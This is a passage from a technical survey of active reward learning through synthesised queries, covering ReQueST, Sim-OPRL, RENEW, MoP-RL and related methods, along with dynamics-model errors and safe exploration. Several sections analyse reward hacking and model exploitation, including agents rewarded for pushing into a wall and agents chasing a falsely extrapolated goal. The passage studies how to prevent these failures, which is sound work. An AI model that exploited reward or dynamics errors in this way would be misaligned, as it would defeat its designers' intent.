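Suppose three candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C are 1 apart, and B and C are 0.9 apart. With μ at 0.1, the pair A and B scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, compared with 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for A and C, so the person would probably see two similar drives. With μ at 0.5, A and C scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.30. The drives are then likely to be easier to tell apart, but one comes from a candidate that is probably wrong. Like λ, μ has to balance two quantities on different scales.

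Katz and colleagues argue that trajectories which maximise a reward function will have realistic features, but this depends on the reward functions. Theirs reward a car for staying in its lane, keeping its speed, driving straight and avoiding the other car, and their weights cannot be negative, so no candidate favours a crash or driving backwards. Neural reward models do not guarantee this. ReQueST's query for high reward also maximises a reward function, the ensemble's average prediction, but in the early rounds on the map it went to an empty corner.

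The 2021 experiment also does not show how much this way of choosing questions helps, because it did not compare these questions with any others. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen this way, and the study tested whether adding a learned feature to the hand-written features improved the reward model.

Queries built from optimal trajectories are also never designed to show a trap, because no candidate reward function favours entering one. Suppose one candidate has a trap in the upper right of the map, another has nothing there, and a third has a second goal there worth 1,000. From (0, 0), the first two produce the same run to the nearby goal, so comparing their best trajectories reveals nothing. The third produces a run to the upper right, which the person will reject in favour of the nearby goal. This rules out the second goal, but a reliable judge would give the same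 answer whether the upper right held a trap or was empty.

Changing the starting point solves this. From (1, 1), the agent goes straight through the trap if it plans with the candidate that has nothing in the upper right, and around it if it plans with the candidate that includes the trap. A person's choice between the two runs can therefore distinguish the candidates. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) and *CRED* (2026) develop this idea by varying the environment as well as the behaviour. The 2025 paper samples candidate weights that differ in direction and plans for each as if it were correct. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, to find the environment in which comparing the plans is most informative. The method still needs a candidate that includes the trap. If every candidate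 has nothing in the upper right, all the runs from (1, 1) go straight through the trap, and the person has no better run to choose. ReQueST's novelty query could still visit the upper right, because it depends only on how far a state is from the labelled ones.

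## When the learned dynamics model is wrong

A query about the upper right of the map relies on a dynamics model that may not have been trained on any data from there. Suppose, unlike in ReQueST's experiment, that a current flows through that part of the map and pushes the agent 0.008 to the right at every step. The recordings all come from the lower left, so the learned model predicts that each move takes the agent exactly where it was heading. The plausibility term measures how well a trajectory agrees with the model, so it can't detect the mistake and can rate a physically impossible query as highly plausible. Raising λ only makes the trajectory agree more closely with the model.

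A learned dynamics model can predict most of a change in state correctly and still be wrong about the quantity that matters. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, ran the same actions in a simulator of a running cheetah and in learned dynamics models of it, and compared their effects on torso speed five steps later. In three models of one design, the predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions). But the part representing torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Five models of a second design did better but were still clearly inaccurate. Vakalis warns that plausibility scores can miss such failures entirely.

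### What a false prediction does to a label

Suppose the left edge of the trap is at x = 0.7, and the agent is just outside it at (0.698, 0.75). The agent tries to move 0.004 to the left. The model predicts it will land at x = 0.694, so the person watching the imagined step labels it "neutral". In the real environment, the current would carry the agent to x = 0.702, inside the trap.

If the reward depends only on where the agent lands, the label is still correct, because the point at x = 0.694 is neutral. If the reward model instead assigns the label to the starting state and action, it learns that moving left from x = 0.698 earns 0, when that move actually earns −10. A current in the other direction could cause the opposite mistake. The dynamics model would predict a step into the trap, the person would label it "unsafe", and the agent would learn to avoid a harmless move.

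A correct label does not keep the agent out of the trap here, because the agent plans with the same dynamics model and still expects to land outside it. If engineers later correct the dynamics model, they can still use the label, whereas they would have to discard a label assigned to the action.

ReQueST's reward model takes the state, the action and the next state as input, so its predictions can depend on all three. This did no harm on the map, where the labels depended only on the next state.

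Correct labels can also be useless. If a wall missing from the dynamics model sealed off the trap, the agent could never enter it. But once the reward model had learned where the trap was, ReQueST's query for low reward would still go there in every round, using up a quarter of the person's labels on the map.

Comparisons have a similar problem. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes to the same goal in a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three because it passes through a wall. A person comparing them may well choose the shorter one. If the reward model credits this choice to states and actions, it may learn that walking into the wall is good, and a real agent could then collect that reward by pushing against the wall indefinitely.

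### Why a search finds the errors

A random trajectory will often miss the place where the model lets an agent through a wall. An optimiser compares many trajectories and keeps the one with the highest score, so it tends to select trajectories whose scores are raised by model errors. This is called *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. In the maze, the model ranks walking at the wall above going around it, although going around is better in reality. The definition follows one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, with dynamics models in place of reward functions.

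The paper proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable. Suppose the agent can make any small adjustment to its action probabilities, and some policies really are better than others. Then a model either ranks all policies exactly as reality does, rates them all the same, or reverses at least one pair. A model that rates some, but not all, policies as equal when they differ must therefore also reverse a pair. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change improves the policy under the model but worsens it in reality, the versions before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the policy's value under the model and its value in reality always rise and fall together, so the rankings must match. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

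A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when the model and reality can disagree about a pair by more than some tolerance ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities for the next state are from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps, about nine times as long, requires an error of 0.0001, which is 100 times smaller.

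δ is the error for the worst state and action, so a dynamics model trained on the lower left can't keep it small. If the map has very little noise, the model's prediction near the trap hardly overlaps with what really happens, so δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon is about two steps, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions, so one would first have to divide the map into cells.

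ReQueST builds its high-reward queries the way an agent builds a plan, so they can exploit errors in the dynamics model just as the finished agent would. The person labeling a query sees the error but can only answer "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and so can't report that, for example, a car has driven through a wall. Queries chosen for disagreement are also at risk, because reward models tend to disagree about unfamiliar transitions, where the dynamics model is likely to be least accurate.

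### Avoiding uncertain dynamics

One response is to keep queries where the dynamics model is reliable. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider cases such as intensive care, where trying out treatments to improve the model could kill patients. Their method, Sim-OPRL, has only a fixed set of recordings and the answers of an expert who compares simulated trajectories. It works as follows:

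1. It trains several dynamics models on different samples of the recordings. The uncertainty about a state and action is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, multiplied by the maximum reward.
2. It also keeps an ensemble of reward models. For each one, it trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertain dynamics.
3. It runs these policies in the learned dynamics model and shows the expert two trajectories from different policies, chosen so that the reward models disagree about which is better.
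4. After the last answer, it trains a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

Disagreement about the reward therefore attracts queries, while disagreement about the dynamics repels them.

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the final policy can be than the best possible one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

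$$H R_{\max}\, \frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where H is the length of a trajectory, R_max is the maximum reward, N_o is the number of recorded transitions, N_p is the number of comparisons, and κ depends on the formula that turns rewards into choices. C_T measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, C_T can be as high as 100, and making up for that would take 10,000 times as much data. If the recordings never show it at all, C_T can be infinite, and there is no guarantee. This would be the case on the map for an agent that starts at (1, 1) when all the recordings are from the lower left.

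More answers shrink only the second term. If the dynamics error alone contributes ε_T to the gap and the engineers can accept a total gap of ε, the number of comparisons they need is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε at 20 points, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples that number. The proof also assumes that the models can represent the true dynamics and reward. Selecting pairs from the recordings instead of simulating them multiplies the second term by another coverage factor, because the recordings then also limit what the engineers can ask the expert about.

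In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from the recordings took about 642, and a method that could act in the real environment took about 75. In a small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty for uncertain dynamics from either the queries or the final policy.

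Because of this caution, the expert will rarely see the upper right of the map. That is acceptable if the agent can do its job without going there.

### Seeking uncertain dynamics

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, do the opposite. Their agent gets an exploration bonus, as in REC, but for uncertainty about the dynamics as well as the reward. It plans by maximising

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r + \lambda_r \sigma^r + \lambda_d \sigma^d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q + \lambda_q \sigma^q\big).$$

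The μ terms are average predictions from ensembles, and the σ terms measure the uncertainty of those predictions. The letter r stands for the reward, d for the dynamics, and q for the value, which is the total reward expected after the planning horizon. The λ weights adjust automatically during training.

The choice between a bonus and a penalty depends on whether the system can still collect real data. UBP2's agent acts in the environment, records where it ends up and retrains the dynamics model, so if an error draws the agent somewhere, going there tends to correct the error. If the recordings are fixed, the error remains, and a bonus could keep producing queries about the same impossible behaviour, wasting the person's time. The risks of collecting real data also have to be acceptable, since UBP2's agent might discover the current by drifting into the trap.

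UBP2 also avoids false labels, because its queries use only segments of behaviour that the agent has performed. It plans with imagined behaviour, but because its queries come from recordings, it does not synthesise queries in the strict sense.

Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with simulated answers. Its success rate, averaged over training so that learning early counts for more, was 76.1%. A version without any of the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing comparisons reached 62.6%. Removing only the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the rate to 69.8%, while removing only the one for uncertain rewards lowered it to 75.5%. The dynamics bonus mattered more, even though the method is for learning rewards, but these comparisons used five runs per task and the effects varied a lot between tasks. On opening a drawer, for example, success fell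 from 77.7% to 58.4% without the dynamics bonus, while on closing a window it rose slightly.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks. The assumptions include accurate uncertainty estimates and a planner that always finds the best plan. An agent could satisfy this bound and still do something disastrous in an early episode.

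ReQueST's acquisition functions ignore uncertainty about the dynamics, so it neither seeks nor avoids situations where the dynamics are uncertain. Avoiding them would suit it better, since its queries cannot improve the dynamics model. But this would also remove the queries about dangers far from the recorded data that make synthesis attractive, so the engineers would need safe recordings that cover more of the environment.

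### Does disagreement reveal dynamics errors?

Both the penalty and the bonus assume that dynamics models disagree where they are wrong. Vakalis tested this with the five models of the second design, which were trained separately on top of the same image encoder. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, keeping the behaviour close to the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678, much higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for language reward models. Under random behaviour, the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so the test found no clear relationship. A follow-up test varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

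This is a problem for query synthesis, which is most useful for asking about behaviour that the recordings do not contain. Dynamics models can share a mistake, just as reward models can. In the example with the current, every model trained on the lower left would probably predict that the agent goes where it was heading. Sim-OPRL's penalty would then be close to zero where it was needed.

Disagreement tracked error more closely in three models of another design, with a rank correlation of 0.776, than in three models of the design that had misjudged torso speed, where the correlation was 0.417. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone on the models used to develop it, but slightly worse on both other designs. Engineers who want to rely on such a score should therefore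 test it on their own model first, including on unfamiliar behaviour.

### Real behaviour seen through a wrong model

Dynamics errors can affect a reward model even if people judge only real behaviour. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that never sees the exact state. It uses noisy observations and a learned dynamics model to calculate a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. If the dynamics model is wrong, the learner may connect a person's sound judgement to the wrong states.

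They assume a finite number of states, a particular mathematical form for the dynamics and observations, and learned parameters that are already close to the true ones. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and people's choices must follow the usual formula for comparisons. Under these assumptions, the expected error in the belief after t steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\; B\Big(\delta_w + \frac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\delta_\theta\Big), \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

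δ_θ and δ_w are the errors in the parameters for the dynamics and the observations, and B limits the size of the features in those two models. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two starting states under the same action. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if some pair of states never lead to the same place. κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations.

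The first factor describes how errors build up. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the error from one step. If κ_P is 0.7, α is 0.75 and the limit is four times. If κ_P is 0.5, α is above 1 and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem needs an environment where the agent's earlier position quickly stops affecting where it is now, so that old errors fade. On the map, one step from the lower left can never end in the same place as one step from the upper right, so κ_P is practically 0 and α is at least 1, whatever the observations.

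Errors in the belief change the features that the learner calculates for each trajectory, and therefore the reward estimate. Zolnouri and Cayci separate the final error into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people answer more of them. The second comes from the inaccurate dynamics, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the data contain too little variety. As with Sim-OPRL, engineers eventually gain more from improving the dynamics model than from asking more questions. Synthesised queries add a risk that the analysis does not cover, because the person is judging behaviour that may never happen.

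### Asking people to repair the dynamics

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use people's answers to improve the dynamics model itself. In their maze example, a person who is asked which route is more realistic will reject the one through the wall, even if they would have preferred it as a way to reach the goal. The new method uses the formula for comparisons but replaces each trajectory's total reward with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model. For a single step, the probability that the person picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 becomes

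$$\frac{e^{\log p_1}}{e^{\log p_1} + e^{\log p_2}} = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping at it, it predicts that the person will find stopping more realistic only 20% of the time. When the person picks stopping, training raises the probability of stopping.

RENEW chooses starting states in proportion to the disagreement between three dynamics models, picks actions at random, and samples several possible outcomes. The judge picks the most realistic outcome, the models train on the judge's choices, and the cycle repeats. If none of the sampled outcomes is correct, the judge can only choose the least wrong one.

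In the main test, each model trained on 500 recorded maze transitions and then received 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions each model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before | After labels from random starting states | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
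| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing where to ask for labels can also keep them from making the model worse. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels from random starting states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

However, learning this way without any recorded transitions took about a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW also did worse than random starting states on two simple control tasks with continuous states when the judge chose between two outcomes at a time. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement predicts error less reliably in continuous spaces. RENEW did better when the judge chose among eight outcomes at a time, which meant far fewer training steps for the same number of labels.

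A program supplied all the labels by measuring which outcome was closest to the true one, so these results do not show how well people would do. The authors expect people to catch obvious violations, such as an agent passing through a wall, rather than subtle ones. The current on the map is subtle. A person who did not already know about it would have no reason to find a step ending at x = 0.694 more or less realistic than one ending at x = 0.702.

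## Whether synthesised queries teach more than observed behaviour

Synthesised queries, unlike recordings of real behaviour, can misrepresent what would really happen, and engineers have to build a generative model before they can use them. They are worth the trouble only if people's answers to them produce a better reward model than answers about recordings, or an equally good one more safely.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* compares synthesised queries with observed behaviour on its three tasks. A simulated user labels ReQueST's synthesised queries, and labels real trajectories from the training environment for the baselines, which represent earlier methods. The researchers then test the reward models in a second environment, with three random seeds per task.

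| Task | Training environment | Test environment | Model behind the queries | Length of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Images of 5 to 9 | Images of 0 to 4 | Trained on all ten digits | One image |
| Map | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (1, 1) | Dynamics written by hand | One step |
| Car racing | The racing game | The same | Learned from recordings | 50 steps |

ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. On the map, its reward model recognised all the unsafe states and its agent never crashed, while the baselines failed 75% of the time.

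The baselines failed on the map because their labels contain hardly any examples of the trap, which lies between the new starting point and the goal. The researchers chose where to put the trap and where to start the agent, so the 75% is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it would be elsewhere.

### Correcting a false goal

The map also shows how query synthesis can catch reward hacking before an agent acts. Early on, the reward model wrongly extrapolated even higher rewards for going past the goal, further up and to the right.

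Suppose the reward model predicts a reward of 0.6 per step in the goal and 0.9 in the upper right corner, and the agent plans 500 steps ahead from (0, 0). Reaching the goal after 40 steps and staying there gives a predicted return of 460 × 0.6 = 276. Reaching the corner takes about 142 steps from the start and gives 358 × 0.9 ≈ 322, ignoring any reward collected on the way. The agent would therefore go past the goal to the corner. An agent starting at (1, 1) would stay there.

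ReQueST's search for high predicted reward ended up in that corner too, and the simulated user labelled the position neutral. If the new label lowers the prediction there to 0.1, the corner is worth only about 36, which is less than the goal. The search may then find another place that the model overrates, so one label isn't always enough.

Real rollouts could have exposed the same mistake, since an agent optimising for the false goal would have moved towards it. But the trap lies in that direction, so the agent might have learned about the false goal and the trap by crashing.

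### Imagining and optimising

Unlike the baselines, ReQueST synthesises behaviour instead of recording it, and searches for behaviour that would be informative. To isolate the effect of the search, the researchers also had the simulated user label trajectories drawn at random from the generative model. The optimised queries did better than these random ones, so the search itself helps.

A map with a small trap shows why. Suppose the trap covers 3% of the map and a generative model spreads its samples evenly. Of 100 samples, three will land in the trap on average, and there is about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that none will. Even three samples in the trap give little information about where its edges are. Once a search has found one unsafe point, it can use the reward models' disagreement to look for the edges.

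The researchers also removed each of the four acquisition functions in turn. Removing disagreement hurt performance on the digits and the map. In car racing, removing the queries synthesised for low predicted reward hurt performance most, which fits those queries' purpose of adding unsafe examples to the training data.

An ablation that removes one function at a time can underestimate functions with overlapping effects. If novelty queries and low-reward queries would each have revealed the trap, removing either one makes no difference, though removing both might be disastrous. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a function is useless. The differences between tasks are more informative, and they suggest that engineers should not drop any of the four functions based on one task.

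### Without a distribution shift

The advantage on the digits and the map disappeared when the researchers removed the distribution shift. When the digits or the agent's starting corner were the same in training and testing, synthesised queries only matched real trajectories or did worse.

This is expected if the main benefit is coverage, since without a shift, real trajectories already come from the situations the agent will face. Car racing had no shift to begin with, so ReQueST's advantage there must come from something else, perhaps the more balanced mixture of good and bad driving.

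The digit result also deserves less weight, because some of the gain may come from the generative model's access to images of 0 to 4 rather than from how the method used them. A useful control would have been to label real images drawn at random from the generative model's training data. If that had worked as well, synthesising queries would have been unnecessary.

Only car racing required a search through learned dynamics, and it was the task without a distribution shift. None of the three experiments therefore tests the situation for which query synthesis seems most attractive, where a *learned* dynamics model has to produce questions about places that the agent's ordinary behaviour doesn't reach. (The later study by Rahtz and colleagues, with human judges, comes closer.)

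### A reimplementation that failed

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) used ReQueST as a baseline on a different problem, where it did badly. In that problem, a program watches one demonstration of someone arranging objects, then has to reach the same goal in a new environment. If the demonstration ends with a triangle beside a circle and a square, the goal might be to put the triangle close to both, or close only to the square.

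Their own method, GEM, represents the goal as a graph whose edges are the relationships that matter. It proposes a change to this graph, such as deleting the edge between the triangle and the circle, and trains a new reward function to match. It can also propose that a relationship does not depend on distance or on rotation. It then looks for a state s that maximises

$$R_{\text{new}}(s) - 0.2\,R_{\text{old}}(s)$$

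and asks the user whether this state satisfies the goal.

Suppose both reward functions give 1 to the arrangement in the demonstration. That arrangement scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the circle is far away, the new function still gives 1 but the old one gives 0, so the arrangement scores 1 and GEM queries the user about it. GEM drops the circle from the goal if the user accepts the arrangement, and keeps the old graph otherwise.

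In eight tasks with a simulated user and three seeds each, GEM greatly improved on the reward function learned from the demonstration alone. ReQueST did not learn a reward function that generalised in any of the tasks. The score was 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.02 for every unit of distance the program moved the objects, so programs that left irrelevant objects alone scored higher.

Both methods synthesise their queries, so this is no evidence that recorded behaviour would have been better. It is also a heavily modified ReQueST. Netanyahu and colleagues list these changes:

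- They trained its four reward models on the expert demonstration first.
- They gave the models a graph-based design like GEM's and only two labels, "good" and "neutral".
- They replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator.
- They limited each query to one step, starting from the end of the demonstration and then from the previous query.

Some of these changes help ReQueST. The last one may have hurt it, because the queries can't jump across the space of arrangements as they did on the map. The amount of training also differed. After its pre-training, ReQueST's networks received 10 updates for every four queries, while GEM's received 5,000 updates per query. Over 30 queries, that is about 75 updates against 150,000. This gap is too large to attribute ReQueST's failure to its choice of queries, although more updates on so few labels might only have led it to memorise them.

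GEM also learns far more from each answer. If it has inferred that a relationship doesn't depend on rotation, it can rotate one labelled arrangement to create any number of new training examples with the same reward. ReQueST has to learn this from separate labels. When Netanyahu and colleagues removed this feature from GEM, it succeeded on only some of the eight tasks. The same happened when they instead stopped it from deleting edges or removed the second term from the formula for choosing queries. Both the quality of the query and how well the reward model generalises from the answer seem to matter.

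For a ninth task, three people each answered 30 queries from each method. GEM again did much better, and it correctly identified that only the relationship between two circles mattered. Each of its queries took about a minute to generate because of the training, which is a long time to wait for a yes-or-no question.

### Who pays for the dynamics model

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, synthesise queries with almost no extra work by reusing trajectories from planning. Their method, MoP-RL, trains a dynamics model and plans with the cross-entropy method. At one random moment in each episode, it saves some trajectories from every round of the planning search. These range from poor behaviour in early rounds to behaviour that the current reward model rates highly in later ones. MoP-RL then uses an ensemble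 of reward models to select the pairs with the most mutual information and submits them for comparison.

The search here optimises only for good behaviour, with a bonus for novelty. The system considers informativeness only afterwards, when it selects from the pool of imagined trajectories. This takes less computation than running a separate search for each acquisition function, but the most informative trajectory may never enter the pool.

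Liu and colleagues point to two differences between MoP-RL and ReQueST. MoP-RL needs one comparison per pair of trajectories instead of a label for every step, which must be less work, since ReQueST's car-racing queries have 50 steps each. They also say that ReQueST plans with the learned reward only after all the questions have been asked, whereas MoP-RL uses the reward model as it improves. This second difference is smaller than it sounds, because ReQueST's query for high reward also uses the latest reward model in every round.

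MoP-RL was tested against PEBBLE, a method that learns without a dynamics model, and both received the same number of comparisons on each task. The table gives the number of complete runs in the environment. For the mazes, it shows MoP-RL's results without demonstrations.

| Task and number of comparisons | Method | Runs before reward learning | Runs during reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
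| Maze, from coordinates (60) | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images (1,000) | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot scratching an itch (80) | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Average reward −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Average reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs significantly fewer interactions with the environment, which is true of the runs during reward learning. In total, however, it used 1,030 runs in the coordinate maze, against 350 for PEBBLE, and about ten times as many as PEBBLE on the itch task. It used fewer overall only in the image maze, where the 25% success rate represents 4 successes in 16 attempts.

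They answer that one dynamics model can serve many people with different preferences. If both methods can reuse their initial runs in the coordinate maze, PEBBLE needs 150 + 200n runs for n people and MoP-RL needs 1,000 + 30n. Both need 1,150 runs for five people, and MoP-RL needs fewer for six or more. So the argument works for a household robot sold to thousands of customers, but not for a reward function that engineers will learn once, unless the initial exploration is much safer than the later runs.

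The experiment also can't show how much the queries contributed, because MoP-RL and PEBBLE differ in how they explore, plan and choose pairs, and any of these could explain the results. A cleaner test would keep MoP-RL's planner and compare imagined pairs with pairs of real runs.

Demonstrations greatly improved MoP-RL's results. With two demonstrations, it solved the coordinate maze in all 16 attempts after 18 runs, when the version without them was still at 0%. With ten, its success rate in the image maze rose from 25% to 68.8%. MoP-RL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs it inside the dynamics model with varying amounts of random noise, and ranks the results on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour. It trains the reward model on these rankings before anyone answers a query. These rankings also use imagined behaviour, and here they may have helped more than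 the choice of queries.

All the comparisons came from a program that never made mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close. Other simulated judges can make mistakes. In one test of imagined queries chosen by ensemble disagreement, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a judge that picks the better trajectory with an average probability of 90%.

### Simulated pairs against recorded pairs

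Engineers often have recordings of past behaviour but can't let the agent act. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) introduces OPRL for this case. OPRL picks informative segments from the recordings for people to compare, then trains the policy on the same recordings. Its queries therefore require no new behaviour, either real or synthesised.

Pace and colleagues compare OPRL with Sim-OPRL, their method for simulating pairs in a dynamics model trained on the recordings. They also test PbOP, which uses comparisons of real runs and so has the advantage of interacting with the environment. The table gives the average number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, over six experiments.

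| Task | Recorded pairs at random | Recorded pairs by disagreement | Simulated pairs | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small test problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated cheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Comparing OPRL with Sim-OPRL gives better evidence for synthesis than the MoP-RL experiment, because both methods use the same general procedure to learn the dynamics, the reward and the final policy. On every task, simulated pairs required fewer preference queries than recorded pairs chosen by disagreement. The reduction was 23% to 30% on the grid world, the four rooms and the cheetah, and much larger on the other two tasks. Even the smaller reductions seem real, since the 95% intervals do not overlap.

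Real runs did at least as well as simulated ones in every case. Pace and colleagues explain that PbOP can improve its dynamics model while it learns what the judge prefers. Simulated runs are therefore not a better source of information when real ones are safe and affordable. Real runs aren't safe with patients, and Pace and colleagues add that hospitals might prefer to show experts synthetic histories instead of real patients' records.

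A system that simulates behaviour is still limited by its recordings. On the star problem, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL with disagreement needed many more comparisons when they had few recordings. Recordings of nearly optimal behaviour worked best, but fully optimal ones made the reward harder to learn because they varied too little.

Sim-OPRL also chooses pairs differently from OPRL, considering only trajectories from policies that might be optimal. Pace and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this restriction. Some of that gain might therefore be achievable without simulation.

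Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, pursue that possibility. They argue that disagreement about rewards can waste questions on places that the best policy would never visit. Their system trains several reward models and then, for each one, a value function, which predicts the total future reward. It selects the two recorded trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, that maximise

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|,$$

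where V_i and V_j are two of the value functions.

Suppose V_i gives the trajectories values of 8 and 9, and V_j gives them 3 and 4. The functions differ by 5 on each trajectory, but both value the second 1 higher than the first, so the score is |5 − 5| = 0 and a comparison would not help to show which function is right. If V_j instead gives them 3 and 1, it values the first 2 higher than the second. The score is then |5 − 8| = 3, and a comparison would help.

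Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten queries on simulated robot-arm tasks, and better performance than earlier methods across walking, manipulation and navigation. If selecting queries from recordings can be this efficient, Sim-OPRL's lead over OPRL overstates the benefit of imagined behaviour. A fair comparison would apply the same criterion to recorded and simulated pairs, and base both on the same recordings. But even with the best criterion, selecting from recordings would still fail on ReQueST's map if no recording shows the trap.

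## Learning about unsafe states from human judgements of imagined behaviour

The trap on the map is only a region with a low reward, but the unsafe states that Leike and Reddy have in mind are more like a robot driving into a ditch or a program sending an embarrassing email to someone's boss. Learning about such states without causing harm is the problem of *safe exploration*. They address what they consider its hardest version, in which the agent initially doesn't know how its environment works or which states are unsafe. Query synthesis could be worthwhile here even if it didn't reduce the number of labels needed, because it lets a person judge an accident without the agent having to cause it.

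### The argument for imagined accidents

The case for learning this way has four premises:

1. An agent that learns by trial and error has to enter an unsafe state to find out that it is unsafe.
2. A learned dynamics model can show the agent entering such a state, or coming close to it, without anything happening in reality.
3. A person watching the imagined behaviour can recognise the danger.
4. A reward model trained on the person's judgements gives low rewards to similar states in reality, so an agent that plans with both models avoids them.

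If all four are true, the agent can learn about danger without harming anyone. In *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues compare this to how people learn about dangers by imagining them.

The first premise also applies to most methods that learn from human feedback, since people usually judge what the agent has already done. It has exceptions. Engineers who know where the cliffs are can write a rule that keeps the agent away from them, and a supervisor can watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Rahtz and colleagues point out that most work on safe exploration relies on extra help of this kind, such as a list of unsafe states or a policy that is already safe. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that constant supervision would usually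 be too much work for people.

One objection is that the dynamics model has to learn from recordings that may contain accidents. If the recordings show random motion near a cliff, something has probably already fallen off. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* gives two replies. One is that engineers can reuse a dynamics model for many tasks in the same environment. If making the recordings causes 60 accidents and the model serves 30 tasks, that is two accidents per task instead of 60. This doesn't help if even one accident would be unacceptable.

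The other reply is to record only careful people. This avoids the accidents but makes the second premise less certain, because a model trained without examples of accidents may be unable to generate one. *VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot's policy together with a video model of the robot, lists over-optimism as one of the main problems with such models and attributes it to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations. To correct this, it runs the policy on a real robot and trains the video model on the results. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures in the recordings or staging mild ones. For example, a vehicle can stop gently against foam barriers, and a robot can drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

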